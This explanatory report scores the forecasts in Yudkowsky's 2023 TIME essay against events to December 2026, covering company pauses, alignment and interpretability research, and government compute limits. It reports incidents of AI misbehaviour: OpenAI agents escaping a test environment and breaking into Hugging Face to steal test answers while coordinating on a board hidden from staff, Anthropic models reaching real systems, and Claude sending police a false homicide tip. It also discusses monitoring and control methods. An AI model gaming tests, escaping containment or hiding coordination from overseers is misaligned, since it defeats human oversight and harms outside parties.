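# How the forecasts in Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 TIME essay "Shut It All Down" have fared

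## What did the essay say, and which of its statements can be scored?

On 29 March 2023 TIME published "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down", an essay in which Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an indefinite, worldwide halt to the training of large AI systems. Yudkowsky is a self-taught American researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000 and helped to found the field of AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue what their makers intend. By 2023 he no longer believed that this would succeed in time. According to *Eliezer Yudkowsky* (2023), a profile TIME published later that year, he had announced a strategy of "Death With Dignity" for MIRI in April 2022, and he put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 99%.

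In the essay, Yudkowsky pleads for a policy and supports his plea with claims about AI companies, governments and the future of children then alive. As of December 2026, some of those claims can be checked against more than three and a half years of events.

### The pause letter

Yudkowsky was responding to *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. Its signers asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI had released earlier that March.

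Training is the computation that produces an AI model from data. As Kraus explains in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), engineers arrange billions of numbers in a mathematical structure, and an algorithm adjusts them over months while it processes trillions of words. One such computation is called a training run. Training compute is the number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) in a run. The largest runs need a GPU cluster, which is a large group of linked AI chips.

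The signers wanted a public, verifiable pause, and wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and outside experts were to use the pause to write shared safety rules. The Future of Life Institute also listed longer-term measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power and liability for harm, and said other AI development could continue. Business Insider counted 1,125 signers in the first days, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total later passed 31,000.

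Yudkowsky did not sign the letter. He wrote that a six-month pause would be better than nothing and that he respected the signers, but he thought they were "asking for too little to solve" the problem. They had written about AI that competes with people, whereas he was concerned about superhuman AI, meaning AI much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. He could imagine a laboratory crossing a critical line on the way there without noticing.

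### The argument

Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that if somebody builds superhuman AI with present methods, the most likely result is that "literally everyone on Earth will die". He argued that engineers do not know how to make an AI care about people, and that a powerful AI without such care would, even without malice, use people and everything they need to live as raw material for its own goals. He allowed that engineers could in principle build in such care, but today's models are "giant inscrutable arrays of fractional numbers", so their makers cannot look inside and check whether they have done so. He compared humans fighting such an AI to a ten-year-old playing chess against a top chess program. He also suggested that the AI could get out of the computer by emailing DNA sequences to laboratories, which already make proteins to order this way.

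Yudkowsky then argued that there is no second try. Engineers normally learn from failure, but a failure with superhuman AI would kill the people who were supposed to learn from it. He added that it took more than sixty years to get from the first work on AI to the systems of 2023, and that making superhuman AI safe "could very reasonably take at least half that long".

Critics have disputed this step more than most. Kraus sees no clear reason to expect a sharp break between AI weak enough to study safely and AI strong enough to be fatal. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, use Microsoft as an example of intermediate power, since nobody could easily shut the company down, yet it cannot take over the world. They argue that if AI systems spend years at that level, people will see failures and correct them. Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares, in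 their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and its online supplement, reply that gradual growth does not help much, because there is still some first system that could kill everyone, and the safety methods for it come from tests on systems that could not.

Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's stated plan was to have a future AI system do the alignment work, and that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had no plan at all. He added that many researchers privately expected a catastrophe but kept working because others would carry on without them. He turned to governments because no single laboratory can solve that problem by stopping.

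His demands in TIME went far beyond the pause letter. He wanted an indefinite halt on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or militaries. (He would have liked to exempt AI trained only on problems in biology, but was willing to drop that exemption if it complicated matters.) Governments were to close the large GPU clusters, track every GPU sold and set a ceiling on training compute. They would have to lower the ceiling over the years, because better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, its members should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", even at some risk of a nuclear exchange.

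### Reception and addenda

The essay came up at a White House press briefing on 30 March, within a day of its publication. A reporter quoted an unnamed expert's line about everyone on Earth dying and asked whether the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, agreed that it "does not sound good". Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development* identified the reporter as Peter Doocy and the expert as Yudkowsky. The White House transcript, *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), records laughter at this point, followed by Jean-Pierre's answer that "there's a comprehensive process in place".

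Much of the online argument was about the airstrike. Yudkowsky replied on Twitter with two clarifications, which forum reprints of the TIME essay include as addenda. On 30 March he wrote that all law ultimately rests on force, and that calling for a law and its enforcement is different from calling for private violence. On 31 March he denied having proposed nuclear first strikes, and said the nuclear risk he meant was that a nuclear-armed country might retaliate after a conventional strike on its datacenter. He granted that most treaties bind only the countries that sign them and that a threat against a non-signatory would be extraordinary, though he cited Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Yudkowsky recalled that TIME had given him one day to write the piece, and complained that opponents still attribute to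 him phrases about bombing or nuking datacenters that he never used.

The addendum of 31 March also contains his plainest forecast. "I do not expect that policy proposal to be adopted", he wrote, and a few sentences later, "I expect that we all die." He allowed that a coalition of nuclear powers could still choose otherwise if enough people changed their minds. He wrote both quoted sentences within two days of publication, without the benefit of hindsight, so they belong with the essay's forecasts.

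### Four kinds of statement

That sentence about adoption is an unconditional forecast, a claim about what will happen regardless of other events. Anyone can check it against what governments did.

The essay's central forecast is conditional. Yudkowsky wrote that everyone dies "if somebody builds a too-powerful AI, under present conditions", and MIRI has stated the forecast conditionally ever since. In *The Problem* (2025), Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues call human extinction the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligent AI with anything like the field's current understanding. Nobody can score this forecast until somebody builds that kind of AI.

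Other statements describe the world of 2023. Nothing DeepMind published later, for example, can change whether it had a plan in March of that year. Later events can test the expectation that things would stay as they were. That expectation is an implied forecast, meaning one that Yudkowsky did not state as a prediction but that his argument needs or his wording conveys. The best-known example concerns a girl named Nina. Yudkowsky quoted an email from his partner about Nina losing a tooth, and wrote of the grief of thinking that she is "not going to get a chance to grow up". The sentence gives no date, but it makes little sense unless disaster comes during her childhood.

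Most of the essay's last part, including "Shut down all the large GPU clusters," consists of recommendations, which can't be scored as predictions. Yudkowsky called for a worldwide halt but wrote two days later that he did not expect one, so it would be a mistake to count the lack of a halt as a failed prediction.

Barnett and colleagues, who founded the AI company Mechanize and have a stake in the dispute, doubt that Yudkowsky's outlook can be tested. They are criticizing the 2025 book in which he and Soares repeat the essay's central claim. They write that a theory is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions about future superintelligence but none about earlier systems. One reader replied that a logical argument can justify worry before any system is capable enough to show the behaviour in question.

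The objection has some force against the conditional forecast, but less than it seems. If somebody builds superhuman AI by methods like today's and people are still alive several years later, Yudkowsky will have been wrong, because he wrote that everyone would die "shortly thereafter". Nobody would be around to record the forecast coming true. A more practical problem is that a defender could reinterpret the qualifier "under anything remotely like the current circumstances" afterwards to explain away any survival, so its meaning needs to be fixed beforehand. A reasonable definition is that developers still produce models by training, still cannot read most of what goes on inside them, and have no safety method that outside experts accept as good enough for superhuman AI. The objection does not apply to the statements about companies, governments and safety research, whose outcomes anyone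 can observe now.

### The scoring rule

A forecast is borne out if events up to December 2026 match its plain meaning in March 2023, including any hedges. It is partly borne out if the main direction was right but an important part failed, or if the evidence is divided. It is wrong if events contradict it, and not yet testable if its condition has not occurred or the period it covers has not ended. Recommendations are not scored. Descriptions of 2023 are judged against the facts of that year, and any forecasts they imply get a separate verdict.

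This rule alone would give too much credit to anyone who predicts the obvious, so we should also ask whether most informed people already expected the same thing. One standard way to measure credit is to divide the forecaster's probability by the probability others gave, and take the logarithm to base 2. Suppose Yudkowsky gave 99% to the forecast that governments would not adopt his proposal, and a typical policy expert gave 97%. If the forecast comes true, he gains only log₂(0.99/0.97), or about 0.03 bits. If it fails, he loses log₂(0.03/0.01), or about 1.6 bits, for his extra confidence. A forecaster who gives 60% to something that others put at 20% gains about 1.6 bits if it happens.

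The figures are only illustrations. Yudkowsky attached no probabilities to the essay's statements, and what "most informed people" believed in March 2023 is a matter of judgement, so any answer to the second question will be rough. The question is still easy to answer for the adoption forecast, because hardly anyone expected governments to threaten airstrikes on datacenters.

The quotations below come from the TIME essay and its addenda.

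| Statement | Kind | What would count for it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I do not expect that policy proposal to be adopted" | Unconditional forecast | Large training runs continue with no worldwide halt | The major powers agree on a binding halt or a falling ceiling on training compute |
| "not on track to be significantly readier in the foreseeable future" | Unconditional forecast | Researchers still lack reliable ways to align or inspect the strongest models | Outside experts come to trust safety methods for much stronger systems |
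| "could very reasonably take at least half that long" (safety of superhuman AI) | Unconditional forecast, hedged | No accepted solution by the early 2050s | An accepted solution well before then |
| "There is no plan" | Description, with the implied forecast that none would soon appear | Companies publish nothing that outside experts find adequate for superhuman AI | A company publishes such a plan and follows it |
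| "vastly, vastly ahead of progress in AI alignment" | Description, with the implied forecast that the gap would last | Capabilities keep growing faster than the ability to understand and control them | Safety research closes much of the gap |
| "others will go on even if they personally quit their jobs" | Description, with the implied forecast that this would continue | Researchers resign or warn, and training goes on | A refusal to continue brings the leading companies to a stop |
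| "I don't know; nobody knows" (whether GPT-5 is self-aware) | Conditional forecast: if GPT-5 is as large a step as GPT-4 was | Experts disagree and have no accepted test | Experts agree on a test and on its result |
| "literally everyone on Earth will die" | Conditional forecast: if somebody builds superhuman AI by present methods | Extinction, which nobody could record | People are alive several years after somebody builds it |
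| "you do not get to learn from your mistakes" | Conditional forecast: if the first attempt at superhuman AI goes wrong | A failure that people cannot reverse | A superhuman system goes wrong, and people survive and correct it |
| "not going to get a chance to grow up" | Implied forecast | AI kills everyone before the young children of 2023 are adults | Those children reach adulthood |
| "Shut down all the large GPU clusters" | Recommendation | Nothing: it is not a claim about the future | Nothing, for the same reason |

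## Have AI companies and safety research gone the way it said?

### Stopping alone

Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that AI researchers believed they "can't unilaterally stop the forward plunge", because others would carry on. For more than three years afterwards, no leading company tried to stop on its own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but it kept building on GPT-4. Elon Musk signed the pause letter and launched his own AI company, xAI, the same year.

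The first exception came in August 2026, when OpenAI announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and an algorithm rewards good results (*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). The pause covered the latest models OpenAI meant to release, and the company kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. OpenAI said it did this because its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with little supervision) had broken into other companies' systems during a test in July, and because an unreleased model called Astra might have reached a dangerous level of hacking skill. OpenAI had never before paused any part of its development over safety, according to Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

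So a leading company can slow down without waiting for its rivals, even at some expense. But the delay lasted only weeks and affected only part of one company's work. Smaller training runs and product work continued throughout, and OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, as Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

By contrast, Anthropic, the Claude developer founded by former OpenAI employees in 2021, withdrew its promise to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. It did so in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Anthropic's stated reason was that if one developer paused while less careful ones went on, the world could end up less safe. This company policy rests on reasoning close to what Yudkowsky had attributed to individual researchers.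 In August, Anthropic maintained that its safeguards made a pause on its most capable models unnecessary, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

Employees of AI companies have made the same diagnosis. On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signers, who included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any laboratory from slowing down by itself. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by racing even though all would be better off if everyone held back. The signers did not ask any company to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy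 Network, who had talked to many of them, said in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) that "they don't want a pause". They wanted the option to pause. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools.

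Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September. He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models, because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's July incident showed what a badly aligned group of agents might do if it were more capable. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators employee-like access, but wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, he called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not get there first, the benefits are large, and he believes that safe AI is possible. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed safe AI was possible.

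Amodei also argues that a pause in 2023 would have achieved little. He says the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so researchers could have learned little about alignment from them, whereas they can learn a lot from today's models. Yudkowsky would dispute how far those lessons apply to superhuman AI. The two men hardly disagree about company conduct, however. Amodei turned to governments because rivals will not slow down together on their own, and Yudkowsky had already turned to governments in 2023.

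Training has continued regardless of who objected, as Yudkowsky forecast, with the small exception of OpenAI's two-week pause. He deserves little credit for this forecast, since few informed people in March 2023 expected a company to stop on its own.

### Fear in private and in public

Yudkowsky also claimed that many researchers working on these systems "think that we're plunging toward a catastrophe", and that more of them dared to say so in private than in public. Private opinions are hard to check, but anonymous surveys help. Katja Grace and colleagues questioned 2,778 published AI researchers in late 2023 for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 10% or more. The median answer was about 5%. Serious worry was therefore common, but most of those researchers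 did not expect the catastrophe. (The survey drew on the whole field, of which employees at the leading companies are a small part.)

The gap between private and public statements began to close soon after the essay. Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that began "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". Altman, Amodei and DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, all signed it. By 2026 such warnings had become routine. Altman told Axios that "we are just sailing in unknown waters" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026), and Pachocki wrote that he was concerned nobody was prepared for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly (The Next Web, *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*).

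Jacob Coxon's account is the best evidence that a gap remains between what people at AI companies say publicly and what they say privately. Coxon, 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and four months at Anthropic, where he worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. He resigned on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". *The AI Apocalypse Bracket* (The Ringer, 2026) reprints a passage in which he wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" and that he heard the same people express fear. He described colleagues who saw the hazards but kept working because they thought a competitor would otherwise move faster.

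Coxon is one witness with a grievance, but Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly backed him the next day. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, quotes Hubinger as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. A manager at a leading AI company could write that under his own name and keep his job, which is hard to reconcile with the picture the essay gave in 2023. The essay's claim about private fear is partly borne out. The fear was real, and some people apparently still soften it for the press, but much more of it is now public than the essay led readers to expect.

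Resignations have not stopped anything either. Several senior safety staff left OpenAI in 2026, including Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems. The resignations may have had some influence, though. Andrew Freedman of the nonprofit Fathom told Axios that even more of OpenAI's researchers would have left without the August pause.

### Alignment homework

When Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI planned to make a future AI "do our AI alignment homework", he was describing published policy in unfriendly words. OpenAI had written in August 2022 that it meant to train AI systems to do alignment research. It argued that people find it much easier to judge such research than to produce it, so they could supervise an AI that produced it. Critics reply that a flaw in the research may go unseen until the system built on it is too powerful to correct, and that a badly aligned AI doing the research would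 have reasons to hide flaws.

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team, called Superalignment, to carry out the plan within four years. Led by the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike, the team was to build an automated alignment researcher of roughly human ability and then run many copies of it on the problem of aligning superhuman AI. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team that month, ten months after announcing it, and moved the remaining members to other groups. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received the promised computing power.

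OpenAI kept the idea of automating research after the Superalignment team ended, but broadened its purpose. In October 2025 Altman announced that OpenAI wanted an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI said it met the first goal on schedule, in one of the posts that *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) draws on. The Superalignment team's system was meant to work on safety, whereas the new one is meant to do AI research in general, including research that makes models more capable. OpenAI also uses models to monitor other models during training, and it expects models to do most of its security work soon. Yudkowsky's description was already accurate in 2023 and fits OpenAI's plans better now.

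### DeepMind's plan

His remark that DeepMind "has no plan at all" was less accurate. Three weeks before the essay, Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah of DeepMind's alignment team had published *Some high-level thoughts on the DeepMind alignment team's strategy*, which outlined work on training models under better human supervision and on detecting dangerous models. The remark was still partly true, because the paper gave the team's view and the company had not adopted it as policy.

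DeepMind has since published much more, including its *Frontier Safety Framework* of May 2024. The framework defines "critical capability levels", at which a model without extra protection could do severe harm, for example by helping an attacker. DeepMind promises to test its models for these levels periodically and to apply security and deployment measures when a model approaches one. Revisions in 2025 extended the framework to cover models that might deceive their operators or resist being shut down.

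The more ambitious document is *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, an April 2025 paper of about 145 pages by Shah and colleagues. They propose two lines of defence against misalignment. Developers first try to train an aligned model, using AI to help people judge answers that are too difficult to judge alone. They then assume this has failed, and restrict and monitor the model as they would an untrusted employee.

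Yudkowsky used "plan" to mean an account of how people could build superhuman AI and survive, and Shah and colleagues do not claim to have solved that problem. They concentrate on systems that match the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of mental tasks, which falls short of the "alien civilization" he had in mind. They assume that abilities will grow without large sudden jumps, so that developers can adapt their methods on the way, an assumption he rejects. They also call their paper a roadmap and list many unsolved problems. It is still a serious research programme, and it would be wrong to say today that there is "no plan at all".

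Yudkowsky's wider statement, "There is no plan", implied that no adequate plan would soon appear. The plainest evidence for this forecast is Hubinger's reply to Coxon, which said that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that Anthropic was not clearly on track to have one. Hubinger is a senior member of Anthropic's alignment team, one of the largest in the world, so the forecast is borne out. It deserves more credit than the forecast about pauses, because OpenAI was hopeful enough in mid-2023 to aim for a solution within four years, though it did not guarantee one.

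### Crossing lines without noticing

Yudkowsky imagined a laboratory crossing "critical lines without noticing", by which he meant thresholds of ability. A company that understands a model's abilities well may still fail to notice misbehaviour that no one is watching for.

The clearest test of the first kind is Astra. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a policy that dates from 2023, sets a "critical" level for hacking ability. A model at that level can find new weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to attack them without anyone directing it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) dates the first warning to 6 August, after a few days of internal tests, and the company published it the next day. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that the model met the threshold. The company noticed quickly, but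 it did so by testing a model it had already built, and at first it could say only that it could not rule the ability out.

Astra may not have been the first model to reach OpenAI's critical level. Nolan reports that after the July incident, several outside experts told Fortune that the models involved, which did not include Astra, might already have reached it. OpenAI has not confirmed this, and it calls Astra the first model it has placed at that level. If the experts were right, OpenAI did cross one of its own lines without noticing.

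The evidence of misbehaviour is much clearer. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the answers to the test. According to The Decoder, OpenAI took at least a week after the first misbehaviour to discover that its own models were responsible. By then Hugging Face had contained the intrusion by itself and contacted the FBI. OpenAI staff later told a security conference that the agents had been cooperating for months beforehand through a message board that employees did not know about.

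Anthropic then examined its own past tests and disclosed on 30 July that some of its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems (Axios, *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, 2026). The test environment had been open to the internet because Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other. In October Anthropic described further cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), and rated them as much less severe, with minimal effects. In one of these, on 18 July, Claude sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a homicide (Wilson, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*, 2026). Anthropic notified the police 81 days later, on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026).

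| Event in 2026 | When it happened | When the company noticed | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents enter other companies' systems | July, after months of unseen cooperation | At least a week after the first misbehaviour | 21 July |
| Anthropic's models gain access to real systems during tests | Before Anthropic's review of past tests | During that review | 30 July |
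| Claude sends police a false tip | 18 July | By 7 October | 9 October |
| Astra may reach OpenAI's "critical" level | Tests in early August | 6 August | 7 August |

OpenAI has since tightened its monitoring, which had covered only the work it considered riskiest. Automated monitors now check all training and testing with tools for its strongest models, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something suspicious. If staff can't show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the run. The monitors use about 20% as much computation as the work they check. They should shorten a delay like July's if they detect the behaviour.

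The forecast has proved partly right. Companies have missed serious misbehaviour for days and sometimes weeks, but the one dangerous threshold that a company has confirmed was found within days of testing. In every case people discovered the problem, mostly late, and stopped it, so none of these lines was the kind Yudkowsky feared most, beyond which nobody can correct the error.

### How far behind is safety research?

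Yudkowsky wrote that AI capabilities were running "vastly, vastly ahead" of alignment, and also ahead of any understanding of what happens inside the models. Interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, has made progress since then. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced some of the steps by which a Claude model reaches an answer. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model first activated an internal representation of Texas and then used it to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced that representation with one of California, the answer changed to Sacramento. Nobody could do this with a commercial model of that size in 2023.

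The same researchers reported that their method gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured a fraction of what the model was doing. In 2025, DeepMind's interpretability team gave up on fully reverse-engineering models. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, and his colleagues wrote in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they would instead work on partial methods with practical uses. OpenAI's new monitoring includes one such method, detectors that inspect the model's internal activity at every word or word fragment it handles. These detectors can flag a suspicious pattern even if no one understands the computation behind it.

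Another approach is to read the reasoning that many models now write out before they answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how far this reasoning can be trusted. They put hints in questions, and when a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time. Pachocki says that OpenAI designs its training to reduce the chance that models learn to hide their intentions in their reasoning.

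Alignment is harder to measure, but the companies' own statements do not suggest that the gap has closed. Altman said in August 2026 that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Amodei asked for slower progress so that safety work could catch up. Neither is a neutral judge, since both run companies that profit from being thought careful and Amodei also wants legislation, but the July incident gives their worries some independent support. The forecast that the gap would last has proved correct, and the forecast that the field was "not on track to be significantly readier" has held so far. Researchers have better tools than in 2023, but they are using them on much stronger models, and no method has gained general trust among outside experts.

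Yudkowsky's remark that making superhuman AI safe "could very reasonably" take at least thirty years cannot be tested yet, since that period runs to about 2053. Amodei is far more optimistic. He believes that one or two additional years spent on alignment before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk. If AI systems can do the research themselves, thirty years of human work might fit into a few calendar years, and Yudkowsky's estimate would fail because of the plan he derided, which was to have AI do our alignment "homework".

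### GPT-5 and self-awareness

Yudkowsky also forecast that if GPT-5 improved on GPT-4 as much as GPT-4 had on GPT-3, people could no longer justifiably call it "probably not self-aware". They would have to say, "I don't know; nobody knows."

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users were disappointed, partly because they had already seen several strong models since GPT-4. But GPT-5 was a large step up from GPT-4. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimates the length of the software tasks a model can complete half the time, measured by how long they take a person. Its 2025 estimates were about nine seconds for GPT-3, five minutes for GPT-4 and 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, a roughly thirtyfold increase each time. The step looks smaller in terms of training compute, because the research group Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5 used less of it than GPT-4.5, the model before it.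 But the essay's condition concerns capability, and by METR's measure GPT-5 roughly met it.

It is harder to say whether people still have grounds for "probably not." Self-awareness can mean that a system has accurate information about its own states, or that it has experiences. Experiments can give some evidence about the first. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Lindsey planted the internal pattern for a concept in a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. Claude Opus 4.1, the best performer, detected and named the concept in about 20% of trials under the best conditions. Lindsey warned that this does not show the model has experiences.

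Researchers disagree about whether AI systems have conscious experience, and they have no accepted test for it. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues proposed in 2025 checking AI systems against indicators drawn from several scientific theories of consciousness, but those theories conflict. The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued the same year that consciousness probably depends on being alive, which would make it unlikely in anything like today's AI. Tom McClelland, a philosopher at Cambridge, thinks the evidence supports neither side and may never support either. When asked about Claude on a New York Times podcast in February 2026, Amodei said Anthropic did not know whether its models were conscious.

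That is nearly the sentence Yudkowsky predicted, and his forecast is partly borne out. Experts openly admit their ignorance, as he expected, but many still think they have reasons to believe that current models are probably not conscious. Kyle Fish, whom Anthropic hired to study the welfare of AI systems, takes the possibility of AI consciousness more seriously than most people in the field. Even he told the New York Times in 2025 that he put the chance that current models are conscious at about 15%.

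## Did governments limit AI training, as it asked and did not expect?

By December 2026, governments had not fully met any of Yudkowsky's demands: a worldwide moratorium, a falling limit on training compute, GPU tracking, and readiness to bomb a rogue datacenter. They had taken some action on chips and diplomacy, mostly for reasons other than his.

### The moratorium and the ceiling

No country has imposed a moratorium, and the largest training runs have kept growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, roughly 24 times as much. Developers seldom publish these figures, and some 2026 models may have taken more than Grok 4.

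Yudkowsky wanted the ceiling on training compute to fall as algorithms improved. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a ceiling set at GPT-4's level in March 2023 would have had to drop about 45-fold by December 2026, to less than 5 × 10²³ FLOP. Training Grok 4 took about a thousand times that much compute.

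Several governments have written training-compute thresholds into law. A developer who crosses one takes on extra duties but may continue, whereas a ceiling would forbid the run. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose "systemic risk". Its developer must test it, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can eventually order a model off the EU market, but the Act sets no maximum size for a training run.

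US President Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP and share their safety test results. Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025. California then passed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026 and uses the same threshold. Large developers that train models above it must publish a safety framework and report critical incidents, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed a similar law in December 2025.

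A real limit on AI training exists only as a proposal. In November 2025, Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI, Yudkowsky's institute, published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that turns the demands of the TIME essay into legal articles. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. For comparison, xAI's cluster had about 200,000 chips when it trained Grok 4. The coalition would also ban research that makes training much more efficient, because it would let developers reach the same abilities while staying under the limit.

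| Rule | Line in FLOP | What happens above it | GPT-4 compared with the line | Grok 4 compared with the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft treaty (no country has adopted it) | 10²⁴ | Training is illegal | 21 times | 500 times |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Extra safety duties | 2 times | 50 times |
| US order of 2023 (revoked in 2025) | 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | One fifth | 5 times |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Published safety framework, incident reports | One fifth | 5 times |

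The pause letter would have let laboratories go on training models up to GPT-4's level. MIRI's limit is about a twentieth of GPT-4's compute, so a developer could not legally repeat that run. This is broadly consistent with the essay, which asked for a ceiling that would be lowered over time. A ceiling that started at GPT-4's level in March 2023 and halved every eight months would have stood at about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP when MIRI published the draft.

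### Tracking chips

Governments have come closer to what Yudkowsky asked for on chips than on training, though their aims differ from his. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, before the essay. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a wider rule that would have required licences for large exports to most of the world. Trump's officials withdrew it in May, before companies had to comply, and in December 2025 Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue. According to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), the US government announced tighter limits on 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

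In May 2025, Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require exporters to ensure that advanced chips can report their location after sale. Reuters reported that August that American officials had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI servers to catch smugglers, and Nvidia later built location software that its customers can choose to install. These measures concern chips that might reach China, whereas Yudkowsky wanted to track every GPU, including those in American datacenters, and to limit what anyone could do with them. Export controls don't limit how many chips an American company can buy. Tracking exported chips could still help a later treaty, because inspectors would need the same technology.

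### Voluntary rules in the United States

Trump has preferred to ask companies for promises. In June 2026 he signed an order inviting them to show the government their models before release. The order allowed 30 days for this review, down from 90 in an earlier draft, according to Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026).

On 29 September, after the summer's security failures, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's name for AI of every kind. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". The companies promised four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times,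 2026) adds that the auditors will check whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and that the companies will try to keep their tools from hacking other systems. Trump also said he was considering a ten-person board to police AI safety.

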